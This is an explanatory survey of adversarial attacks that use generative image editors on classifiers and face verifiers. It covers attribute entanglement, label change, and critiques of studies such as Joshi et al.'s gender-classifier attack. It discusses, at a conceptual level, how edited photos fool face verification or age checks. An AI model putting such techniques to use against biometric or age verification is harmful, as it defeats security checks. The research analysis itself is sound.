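# When attribute edits change the true label: entanglement, identity drift and class drift in adversarial image editing

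## Image editors, classifiers and face recognition

An adversarial example is an input, often an image, that someone has built or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Early research dealt with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Attackers can now also use a generative image editor, a model that can add glasses to a face, age it, dye its hair or give an object a new texture. These edits are visible, but they may still lead an image classifier to the wrong category or a face recogniser to the wrong person. Whether the answer is wrong depends on what the edited image shows. If an edit has turned a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra, a classifier that outputs "zebra" is correct, and the image is not an adversarial example.

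An image classifier takes one image and returns one label from a fixed list. The *target model* is the classifier or face recogniser that an attacker wants to fool. The *true label* is the correct answer for an image on a stated task, whatever the target model outputs. Researchers call the source of that answer the *oracle*, which is usually a group of human judges.

### Adversarial examples with and without a bound

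Write x for the original image and f for the classifier. In the older kind of attack, the attacker looks for a second image x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how much the pixel values have changed, and ε is a small limit on it. Researchers use several norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all pixel values, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, every pixel value can change by up to 8, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

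The bound on the perturbation makes the attack hard to notice and also keeps the true label unchanged. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, point out that earlier researchers could take the true label of x′ for granted because x′ lay so close to an image that already had one. For example, a picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after its pixels shift by a few grey levels.

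Their own definition drops the bound. An image x is an *unrestricted adversarial example* if the oracle can label it and the oracle's label o(x) differs from the classifier's label f(x). Their example is a stop sign that an attacker makes from scratch, in a different typeface and a smaller size, and that people still recognise as a stop sign.

Defences against bounded attacks do not cover such images. Some come with a certificate, a proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the classifier's answer on a given image. Song and colleagues trained a generative model to draw handwritten digits of a chosen class, searched its output for digits that a certified classifier got wrong, and showed each one to five paid workers. For the stronger of two certified classifiers, the certificate guarantees that bounded attacks (ε = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1) succeed at most 5.8% of the time. Of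 the generated digits that this classifier got wrong, 88.8% had the intended label according to a majority of the workers. As Song and colleagues say, this does not break the certificate, which covers only small changes to a given image. For the digit 1, though, the workers confirmed the intended label in only 57.3% of cases, so more than four in ten of those apparent successes were not adversarial examples.

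Without the bound, somebody has to look at the pictures. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that requires this. The target model answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker wins only if every human judge agrees that the picture unambiguously shows one of the two, but the model confidently gives the other.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) also requires that human ratings of how modified a picture looks stay, on average, within a set tolerance of the ratings for untouched pictures. This condition tests whether people notice the attack. It doesn't test whether the true label has changed, because a photograph can look obviously retouched and still show the same person. An attacker at an unattended passport gate also has little reason to meet it. For visible edits, the wider definition is more useful because it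 requires only that the model is wrong and the true label is intact.

### How an editor learns to change one attribute

An attacker might want to alter a photograph of a woman of thirty-five so that she looks thirty years older. An *editor* is a generative model that takes an image and a requested attribute change and returns an edited image. An *attribute* is any nameable visual property, such as age, eyeglasses or hair colour. For faces, the request can be a list of attribute values, a description in words or another face with the wanted look (Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues, 2022, *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks*).

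An edit should change only the requested attribute. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, say that an editor used in attacks should reproduce the parts of the image that are meant to stay the same, and should be able to vary the attributes independently while barely changing those parts.

Such a model is hard to train because nobody has a photograph of this woman at sixty-five, in the same pose and light, to compare with the output. *AttGAN* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017) introduced an editor of the same name that can be trained without such a photograph. It was trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes. An encoder turns the photograph into an internal code, and a decoder produces an image from that code and a list of thirteen attribute values. The list is the condition in "conditional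 editor". To age the woman, the attacker changes the age entry and leaves the other twelve alone. Age is a yes-or-no attribute here, so AttGAN cannot age her by exactly thirty years, although settings between 0 and 1 do produce intermediate faces.

Training adjusts the network to reduce three losses, each a number that measures how far an output falls short.

The *reconstruction loss* is meant to preserve the rest of the picture. Given the photograph's own attribute values, the decoder should return the original photograph. The loss is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the photograph and the decoder's output.

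The *attribute-classification loss* measures how well the edited image matches the requested attributes. A separate classifier, which learns from real photographs and their labels, outputs a probability for each attribute of the edited image. If the request was "old" and the classifier gives "old" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that attribute is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 2.3. The total loss is the sum over all thirteen attributes, so giving the woman a moustache while ageing her raises it.

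The *realism loss* comes from another network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the editor to tell edited images from real photographs. The editor's loss falls as its images become harder to distinguish from real ones. Most writers call this the adversarial loss, and call a generator trained this way a generative adversarial network, or GAN. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples.

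AttGAN's total is 100 times the reconstruction loss, plus 10 times the classification loss, plus the realism loss; the weights bring the three to a similar size. He and colleagues also trained versions with one loss missing:

- Without the classification loss, the editor simply returned its input.
- Without the realism loss it did much the same, with some noise on top. He and colleagues suspect that the noise worked like an adversarial attack on their own attribute classifier, which registered attributes that the image did not have.
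- Without the reconstruction loss, the requested attributes appeared, but the identities of the faces changed a lot and the images had many artefacts.

The reconstruction loss is the main thing that keeps the woman recognisable, but it applies only when the attributes stay the same. Training checks the aged face only for the thirteen attribute probabilities and general realism, so the face of a different sixty-five-year-old woman could pass. He et al. argue that the ability to keep detail carries over from reconstruction to editing because the two tasks are very similar and share the whole network. This is plausible, and their results look good, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Editors often change other properties along with the requested one, a tendency called attribute entanglement.

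### Latent-space editors and instruction-following editors

A generator turns a list of numbers, its *latent code*, into an image, and the *latent space* is the set of all such codes. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, edit faces by moving through this space, with no further training of the generator. They take a finished GAN, generate 500,000 faces from random codes, and score each face for age with a classifier. They then look for a flat boundary in the latent space with the codes of young faces on one side and the codes of old faces on the other. If n is the direction at right angles to that boundary, of length 1, the edit is

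new code = z + αn,

where z is the code of the original face and α sets how far to move. In their model the age score rises in proportion to α. AttGAN's training at least contains a term for keeping the rest of the picture. Here there is no such term, and what else changes along with age depends on how the generator has arranged its codes.

The woman's photograph did not come from a generator, so it has no code, and someone has to find one before editing it. They can search for the code whose image comes closest to the photograph or train an encoder to predict it. This step is called inversion. If inversion misses a detail of her face, that detail is already missing before the ageing edit is applied.

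Most newer editors take their orders in ordinary language. Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, date the dominance of diffusion models in this field from 2022. To train a diffusion model, developers compress a real image into a code z₀ and mix in random noise, so that at step t the mixture is

√wₜ · z₀ + √(1 − wₜ) · noise.

As t grows, the weight wₜ falls until the mixture is almost entirely noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and an accompanying text. To make a picture, the model starts from noise and removes some of it at each step. An instruction-following editor also takes the source photograph as input, along with an instruction such as "make her look thirty years older".

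InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this kind, learned from triplets of source image, instruction and edited image, which its developers produced with the language model GPT-3 and an image generator. Unlike AttGAN, it had a target image for each edit. But the targets were synthetic, and the editor also learned any unwanted changes between the source and target images.

Some recent systems combine diffusion with autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. The commercial editors of 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana 2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5 Pro. They accept free-form instructions and one or more reference images, and need no training on the person in the picture. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (Ren, Zhang and Xia, 2026) states that such models get the subject's identity only from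 the input to each request.

### How a face verifier decides

Face verification answers one question about two photographs: do they show the same person? The system finds and crops the face in each. A neural network then turns each face into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers, typically several hundred. The network's training brings the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and pushes those of different people apart. Next the system compares the two embeddings, u and v, usually by their *cosine similarity*:

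cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the lists. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, the toy embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. Finally, the system accepts the pair if the score reaches a *threshold*.

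Two rates measure how often the decision is wrong. The *false match rate* is the share of different-person pairs that the system accepts, and the *false non-match rate* is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes both as key measures in the face-recognition tests of NIST, the US standards agency. Both rates depend on the chosen threshold T, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) writes them as functions, FMR(T) and FNMR(T).

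Some made-up scores show how moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ten pairs of photographs of the same person score 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.33. Ten pairs of different people score 0.47, 0.38, 0.31, 0.26, 0.21, 0.17, 0.12, 0.08, 0.03 and −0.04.

| Threshold | Different-person pairs accepted (false match rate) | Same-person pairs rejected (false non-match rate) |
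|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| 0.40 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 0.50 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.60 | 0 of 10 (0%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

No threshold removes both errors, because the lowest same-person scores lie below the highest different-person score. An operator has to decide which error is worse. In practice operators want false match rates far below those in the table, which changes the threshold a lot. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) measures the distance between embeddings, so a smaller number means a closer match. For one recogniser, it accepts pairs up to 1.24 apart if one false match in a thousand is tolerable, but only up to 0.60 apart if the limit is one in ten thousand.

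If the aged photograph of the woman scores 0.45 against the original, the verifier accepts the pair at a threshold of 0.40 and rejects it at 0.50.

Researchers also use this number to judge editors, calling the similarity between the embeddings of the original and edited faces the *identity-preservation score*. Ren and colleagues use a variant that compares the edited face with an average embedding from several photographs of the subject. They found a mean score of 0.68 for GPT-Image-2 and 0.62 for Nano Banana 2. They work for Phota Labs, which sells a product for keeping identities stable, so they have an interest in showing that editors fall short. They also report the share of edited images that reach each threshold, since many images could score much lower than the mean.

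### One photograph, three tasks

The attacker now submits the aged photograph to three systems, hoping for a wrong answer from each. An identity verifier checks whether it shows the same person as the unedited photograph on file. An age classifier assigns the face to an age group, and a gender classifier labels it male or female. Each task has its own true label, and making the woman look thirty years older may affect each label differently.

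## When an edited image has a new true label

An attacker who ages a photograph, and then counts any change in the classifier's answer as a success, assumes that the correct answer has stayed the same. The assumption rests on a short argument:

1. The original image has the true label y.
2. The editor changed only the attribute a.
3. On this task, y does not depend on a.

Therefore the edited image still has the true label y.

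Let an image consist of an attribute a and everything else, b, and let y = o(a, b) be the oracle's label for it. A clean edit replaces a with a′ and leaves b unchanged. If the label does not depend on the attribute, the edited image keeps the same label, o(a′, b) = y.

Attackers who make tiny pixel changes can assume that the true label stays the same because the edited image is so close to the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls this assumption "truth proximity". Visible edits change the image too much for attackers to rely on it.

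### How the argument can fail

Fazlija and colleagues point out two ways the choice of original image can let an attacker claim an empty success. If the model already misclassified the original, the attacker can leave it unchanged and report an error. If the original has two acceptable labels, as a photograph of a laptop on a desk might, the attacker only has to switch the model's prediction from one to the other. Their definition therefore admits only originals that have exactly one correct label and that the model classifies correctly.

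The editor may also change more than the attacker asked for. If the attacker requests glasses, the output may have glasses and a different jaw. If the jaw has changed enough, the picture shows someone else, and a verifier that rejects it is correct. A brighter background doesn't change who is in the picture, so rejecting the picture can still be an error if everything the editor changed is irrelevant to the label. But the attacker then needs to know everything that changed, and can't learn that from the request.

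Even an edit that changes only the intended attribute fails if the true label depends on that attribute. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives an example from a classifier that sorts faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". A program searching for a change that would flip the classifier's answer altered the mouth until the person really was smiling, so the new answer was correct.

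*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) addresses the same problem for edited sentences. It notes that research on adversarial inputs commonly assumes the label stays the same after an edit, and warns that this assumption can produce wrongly labelled data. To address this, it uses a second classifier that compares each original with its edited version and predicts whether the label has flipped.

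Whether a label depends on an attribute can also vary with the size of the change and the rest of the picture. Colour may not matter for a fruit with an unmistakable shape, but it may decide the label of a plain round one. A false premise removes the reason for believing that the label is unchanged, but it does not prove that the label has changed.

### The four outcomes of an edit

If the classifier was right about the original, an edit can end in four ways.

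| | Prediction kept | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| **True label kept** | Harmless edit: the classifier is still right | Perturbation-based adversarial example: the classifier is now wrong |
| **True label changed** | Invariance-based adversarial example: the classifier is now wrong | Correct update, provided that the new prediction matches the new label |

The names of the two errors come from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018). Here D is the classifier, o is the oracle, x is the original image and x* is the altered image. In a perturbation-based adversarial example, an algorithm has turned x into x* such that D(x*) ≠ D(x) and D(x*) ≠ o(x*). The classifier is too sensitive to an irrelevant change. In an invariance-based adversarial example, o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x), so the classifier is not sensitive enough to a relevant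 change. Neither definition limits the number or size of the pixel changes.

If an editor turns a brown horse grey in a photograph, "horse" is still the correct label and "zebra" is a perturbation-based error. If the editor instead adds stripes and a stiff mane until people see a zebra, "zebra" is a correct update and "horse" is an invariance-based error. If the classifier answers "tiger" for this second image, Jacobsen and colleagues' formal definition counts the error as perturbation-based, because the prediction has changed from "horse" and is wrong, although their explanation of the term describes images whose true label has stayed the same.

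An attacker's program usually records only whether the prediction changed, so it cannot distinguish a perturbation-based adversarial example from a correct update to a new true label. Diochnos and colleagues show that the choice of definition for an adversarial example can hide this problem. Researchers compare the prediction for the altered image with the prediction for the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered image. The three comparisons agree if the model classified the original correctly and the edit did not change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third because it is the only one that does not count a correct update as an error. It is also the hardest to use, because researchers usually have no labels for altered images. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) measures errors against the original's label for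 this reason.

The same picture can be an example of either kind of error. Imagine a faintly striped animal that people call a zebra and the classifier calls a horse. If the attacker started from a photograph of a horse, the true label changed but the classifier kept its original prediction. If the attacker faded the stripes in a clear photograph of a zebra that the classifier had labeled correctly, only the prediction changed. Jacobsen and colleagues describe this change of reference point as the key difference between the two types.

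They also showed how much of a picture a classifier can ignore. They built a classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture into a long list of numbers, but classifies it using only one score per category from that list. They combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the classifier backwards to produce a new image. This image looked like the second picture but had exactly the scores of the first. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they could combine almost any visible content with any set of scores. A search-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary network.

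### Why reducing one error can increase the other

Developers often defend a model by training it to give the same answer for every image within a distance ε of the original. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the distance measure does not match the oracle's judgement, no choice of ε rules out both changing the answer when the true label stays the same and keeping the answer when the true label changes.

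Let x be a picture of a handwritten 3. Let x₂ be the closest picture with a different true label, perhaps a 5, and call its distance from x ε*. Pixel distances are a poor guide to what a picture shows, so there may be another picture, x₁, that is farther away than x₂ and still shows a 3. Shifting the digit sideways can have this effect, because it changes many pixels. The developer then has two options:

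- With ε no larger than ε*, the training does not cover x₁, so the model may still misclassify it. A perturbation-based error remains possible.
- With ε larger than ε*, a model that meets the requirement has to call x₂ a 3. That is an invariance-based error.

To avoid the problem, a distance would have to place every picture of a 3 closer to x than any picture of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance for all classes is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could keep one reference picture per class and give each new picture the label of the nearest reference.

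The proof doesn't imply that every model must make both errors, since a perfect classifier makes neither. A perfect classifier would still fail a robustness test with ε above ε*, because it would correctly change its answer for x₂. Tramèr and colleagues tested real models on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

The researchers wrote a program that altered 100 test digits, making each one resemble a nearby digit of another class. One version changed as few pixels as possible. Another could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a label other than the original.

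| Limit on the change | Altered by program: new label | Altered by hand: new label |
|---|---|---|
| As few pixels as possible | 55% | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unedited digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. In the version that changes few pixels, the successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

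Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the program's images whose true label had changed. At the 0.4 limit, an undefended network gave the new label 51% of the time, while five defended models did so 8% to 27% of the time. Some of those defences were not designed for changes this large, but Binary-ABS, which scored lowest at 8%, had a reported accuracy of 60% against ordinary attacks at the same limit.

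They also tested a model with a certificate guaranteeing that, for 87% of test digits, the model will still give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 program-made images at that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human judges' label only about 60% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it matched their label 12% of the time. The certificate is mathematically correct, but the label it guarantees is no longer the true one for many of these images.

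Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, confirmed the trade-off with another MNIST model. Training it against perturbations raised its accuracy on perturbed digits from 0% to 88.9%, but lowered its accuracy on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues also compared the effects of training on 500 program-made images with human labels and with labels assigned by the program. Ten people labelled the images, and their most frequent answer was used as the human label. A standard model's accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 95.0% after further training with the human labels, and to 7.9% with the program's labels.

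Digits are an easy target because a few strokes can turn one into another, but even tightly limited edits can change the true label of a photograph. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the common limit of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, for the change to each pixel value. From a small study with human judges, they estimate that about 10% of the attack images no longer fit their original label. The attacks targeted a defended network, and other researchers have found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on undefended networks.

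Attribute edits have no pixel bound, but defending against them carries the same risk. A developer might train a face verifier to accept every output of an ageing editor as the original person. If some of those outputs show somebody else, the verifier learns to accept other people as that person.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Attackers are not the only people who look for small changes that flip a model's answer. A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have received the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, compares her with an applicant who gets the loan by claiming two pets that she doesn't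 have. The same calculation can find both changes. It looks for the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), desired output),

where d measures how far the input has moved, d′ measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them.

This overlap has led some researchers to treat the two as the same thing. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which brought the idea to machine learning, suggests they differ because a useful counterfactual comes from a "possible world", whereas adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject this distinction because adversarial images can still fool classifiers after being printed and photographed. They consider the two formally equivalent, but argue that a change of income explains something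 and a change of pixel values does not, because only income means something to the person who gets the explanation.

Freiesleben imagines an image classifier that gives the true label for every image that has one. Starting from a 3, one can still find the nearest image with a different output, for instance a 9 that looks much like the 3. This image is a counterfactual, and it shows where the classifier separates 3s from 9s. But it really is a 9, so the classifier has labelled it correctly. A perfect classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may have the right or the wrong label. He adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be as close to the original as possible, but an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's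 purpose.

One objection is that this distinction makes no difference in practice. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, prove that some popular explanation and attack methods become equivalent under certain settings. For instance, two methods that search a generative model's latent space have the same objective if they share the generator and may change the same features. If an explainer and an attacker end up with the same image, the definition doesn't seem to help them decide whether it is a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. Freiesleben himself concedes that true labels are often expensive or unknown.

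The objection confuses how someone found an image with what the image shows. If two methods return the same image, it has one true label, and the classifier is either right or wrong about it. People can also try to check whether an edit changed the true label. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations*, built a verification step for counterfactuals that tests whether a change affected the true class probabilities or merely fooled the classifier. The cost of labels limits how often people can apply the definition, but it does not make the definition wrong.

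Realism remains the main rival criterion. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) defines both counterfactuals and adversarial examples as images that are close to the original and receive the desired prediction. Under its definitions, such an image is a counterfactual if it is probable under the distribution of real data and an adversarial example if it is improbable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also distinguishes them by plausibility.

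For faint pixel noise, it usually makes no difference whether we classify an edited image by its realism or by whether the model misclassifies it, but for attribute edits it can. Misclassification is the better criterion in both of the following examples. Suppose an editor adds convincing glasses to the woman's photograph and a verifier rejects her. Vaeth and colleagues' definition makes the image a counterfactual because it is realistic, even though the verifier is clearly wrong. Now suppose an editor turns a horse into a zebra but leaves some ugly artefacts, and the classifier outputs "zebra". The same definition makes this image adversarial because it is unrealistic, even though the classifier is right.

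Freiesleben also suggests defining adversarial changes without labels, as small changes to causally irrelevant features that alter the prediction. This definition restates in causal terms the claim that the label does not depend on the edited attribute. It requires at least part of a causal model, and he doubts that causal models suit pixels. Attributes should be easier, since most people can say whether hair colour affects who someone is.

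### A definition based on human votes

Freiesleben's definition applies only to inputs that have a true label, and he accepts that some have none, because experts disagree or the picture is too unrealistic. Fazlija and colleagues replace the true label with something that researchers can measure. They write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels that human annotators give to image x. The original must have one correct label, which the model f gets right. The edited image x′ is then an unrestricted adversarial example if

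- the most common human label is the same for x and x′, and
- f(x′) differs from that label.

They add the limit on visible modification described earlier, and their own experiments concern that limit.

The definition has a gap because it requires only the original image to have a single correct label. Suppose every annotator calls the original a lemon, but after the edit 40% call it a lemon, 35% a lime and 25% something else. "Lemon" is still the most common label, so a classifier that outputs "lime" counts as fooled, even though 60% of the annotators no longer call it a lemon. Brown and colleagues' unanimity rule and a 70% threshold like Tramèr and colleagues' would both reject this image.

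### How the task changes the label

The woman of thirty-five, aged by thirty years, shows how much depends on the exact question.

For the age classifier, the attacker has edited the attribute that the label describes. If the task is to estimate how old the face looks, the true label moves from the thirties to the sixties, and the classifier is right to change its prediction accordingly. If the task is to establish how old she was when the photograph was taken, the correct answer is still thirty-five. Human judges who see only the edited picture will also get that wrong, so the true label should come from a record such as a birth certificate. A website that checks ages needs the user's actual age, so a fifteen-year-old who submits a picture edited to look forty has fooled it, even if every judge would say forty.

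For the gender classifier, an edit that changes only age does not change the true label. But an editor may also shorten the hair or make the jaw heavier, until most judges would label the person's gender differently.

In identity verification, the label records whether two photographs show the same person. People stay the same person as they age, so the label doesn't depend on age as such. But an image editor may produce an older face that the person would never have grown into. "The same person" can also mean several things when one of the faces is synthetic.

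The true label of a lemon recoloured green depends on the available labels and on who judges the image. Colour is irrelevant if the labels are "fruit" and "vegetable", but if they include "lemon" and "lime", many people will now choose "lime", because colour is one of the main ways they tell the two apart. A botanist might still say "lemon", because of the pointed tip and because unripe lemons are green. Freiesleben's definition relies on expert judgement where possible, while Fazlija and colleagues count the annotators' votes. If the experts say "lemon" and most annotators say "lime", a classifier that outputs "lime" is wrong under Freiesleben's definition and right under Fazlija and colleagues'. Anyone who reports an attack on such an image therefore has to state the list of labels and who the judges were.

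### A morph with no sharp boundary

An editor can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in a hundred small, equal steps, none of which seems to change what the picture shows. Each step therefore seems to preserve the label, but if all hundred did, the correct label for the final picture of a dog would still be "cat".

*ECINN* (2021) describes how an image near the point where a classifier switches from cat to dog may show something in between, with ears that belong to neither animal. Browne and Swift borrow a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that many concepts have "blurred edges" but are still useful.

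The following votes are invented. Judges could answer "cat", "dog" or "cannot tell".

| Progress of the morph | Cat | Dog | Cannot tell | Most common answer | Animal with at least 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Cat | Cat |
| 30% | 82% | 4% | 14% | Cat | Cat |
| 45% | 46% | 22% | 32% | Cat | None |
| 50% | 34% | 33% | 33% | Cat | None |
| 55% | 23% | 45% | 32% | Dog | None |
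| 70% | 5% | 81% | 14% | Dog | Dog |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | Dog | Dog |

Suppose the classifier switches to "dog" at the halfway point. Under the most-common-label rule, the halfway image is an adversarial example because "cat" leads by one percentage point. Five steps later, "dog" is the correct output under the same rule. The judges' answers change gradually, but the rule sets a sharp boundary, which a slightly different group of judges would move.

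The full distribution describes the morph better. The repeated argument fails because each step preserves the label only approximately. Support for "cat" falls by an average of one percentage point per step, which adds up to a complete change over a hundred steps. At the halfway point, a third of the judges answer "dog", so calling a classifier fooled for giving the same answer would overstate the error.

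The judges need an option to decline, or their guesses will be indistinguishable from opinions. Tramèr and colleagues' theory includes a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that "I do not know" is a plausible answer to a deliberately confusing picture. Even with that option, we cannot tell from the votes why people disagree. A dark photograph of a real cat may split the judges as evenly as the morph does, although the photograph has a definite true label.

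An attack success rate still requires a decision about each image. A reasonable compromise is to count the label as kept if a large majority of judges choose the old label, as changed if a large majority agree on a new one, and as undecided otherwise. With a 70% threshold, the images at 45%, 50% and 55% are undecided, and an attacker could not count any of them as successes. This rule needs more than a handful of judges, because if people in general are evenly split between two labels, ten judges will produce a majority of at least seven about one time in three. With forty judges, the same even split will produce a 70% majority less than 2% of the time.

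## What two early attacks assumed about the label

In 2019, two research groups used attribute editors to attack face models, one targeting a gender classifier and the other targeting face verifiers. Both assumed that the edits did not change the true label, and neither checked this with human judges.

### Fooling a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues describe a face photograph as a combination of invariant features, "relevant to the identity of the person", and attributes that can vary, such as hair colour and eyeglasses. Changing only the attributes should produce a natural picture that a human observer accepts and a classifier gets wrong. But their target model predicts gender, and an edit can preserve someone's identity while making a woman look like a man.

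Their definition of an attack doesn't mention the oracle. An editor G turns the image x into x̃ = G(x, a), where a is a list of attribute values, and the attack succeeds if f(x̃) ≠ f(x). Their theoretical analysis uses a different measure of error,

β = P[there is an x̃ in S such that f(x̃) ≠ y],

where S is the set of permitted edits and y is the label of the original. Every image in S therefore keeps the label y by definition. Either measure can count a correct update as an error, which is the problem that Diochnos and colleagues identified.

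The attacker has full access to the classifier. The attack starts from the photograph's own attribute values, calculates how a small change in each would affect the classifier's output, adjusts the values accordingly and repeats until the predicted gender changes. Most of the experiments used Fader Networks, editors whose encoder learns to remove an attribute from the internal code so that the decoder has to rely on the attribute value it receives. To change several attributes, the researchers trained Fader Networks on several at once, chained single-attribute networks or used AttGAN.

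They used 500 randomly chosen test images to attack a small network trained on CelebA. They report a starting accuracy of 99.7%, although their supplement gives 95.6% for the gender classifier. Most of the later drops in accuracy were much larger than this difference.

| Attributes the attacker could change | Accuracy after optimised edits | Accuracy after the worst of ten random edits |
|---|---|---|
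| Eyeglasses | 52% | 89% |
| Age | 35% | 96% |
| Nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| Eyeglasses, age and nose shape, in a chain | 18% | 55.6% |
| AttGAN: eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache and hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN: the same five, plus eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

For the last column, the researchers drew ten random sets of attribute values for each image and kept the edit that gave the classifier the largest loss. Because the classifier has only two possible answers, an image counts as correct only if the classifier got all ten edits right.

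The pixel changes here are too large to ensure that the true label stays the same. To compare their method with pixel attacks, Joshi and colleagues limited those attacks to the largest pixel change found in their own multi-attribute edits, which was 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is about 222 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, where a common limit for bounded attacks is 8.

### When random edits beat optimised ones

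The 70.4% and 32.8% for the five AttGAN attributes are odd, because a perfect search could never do worse than random guessing over the same edits. On at least 188 of the 500 images, a random edit changed the prediction but the optimised search did not.

The search may have got stuck. It moves in small steps from the original attribute values, so it can miss a successful edit farther away if no small step brings the classifier closer to an error. A random draw can land on that edit directly.

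The random edits may also have changed the true label. A draw that gives a woman a heavy moustache could make most judges see a man, and "male" would then be the correct label for the face's apparent gender. The optimised search may have produced milder edits, because it stops as soon as the prediction changes. Both explanations could be true if the search missed large moustache edits that the random draws found.

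We cannot separate the effect of the moustache from the effect of the editor using this table, because every AttGAN set includes a moustache and none of the Fader Network sets does. It would help to know how many of the changed predictions went from female to male, since adding a moustache should push predictions mainly in that direction. Human judgements of the edited faces would help more.

Joshi and colleagues also state that the classifier gets most random edits right. This can be consistent with the 32.8%, because the table reports the worst of ten attempts. If every random edit had the same chance of changing the prediction, that chance would be about 11%, since 0.895 to the tenth power is about 0.33. If the prediction changes easily for some photographs and never for others, the average chance could be as high as 67%.

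The paper highlights the effect of adding eyebrows, which lowered accuracy after optimised edits by about 30 percentage points. This is weak evidence that eyebrows are especially effective at fooling the classifier. An attacker with six attributes can make every edit possible with five, and random edits to those five had already brought accuracy down to 32.8%. The attack may have improved only because the search worked better with the sixth attribute. Eyebrows are also a gender cue, so the classifier may have been right to change its prediction in some of the extra successes.

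### What the gender study left untested

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a human check of perceived gender. The supplement notes that Song and colleagues paid people to confirm the class of their generated images. It describes editing a given photograph as harder than generating a new one, but an edited photograph needs the same check.

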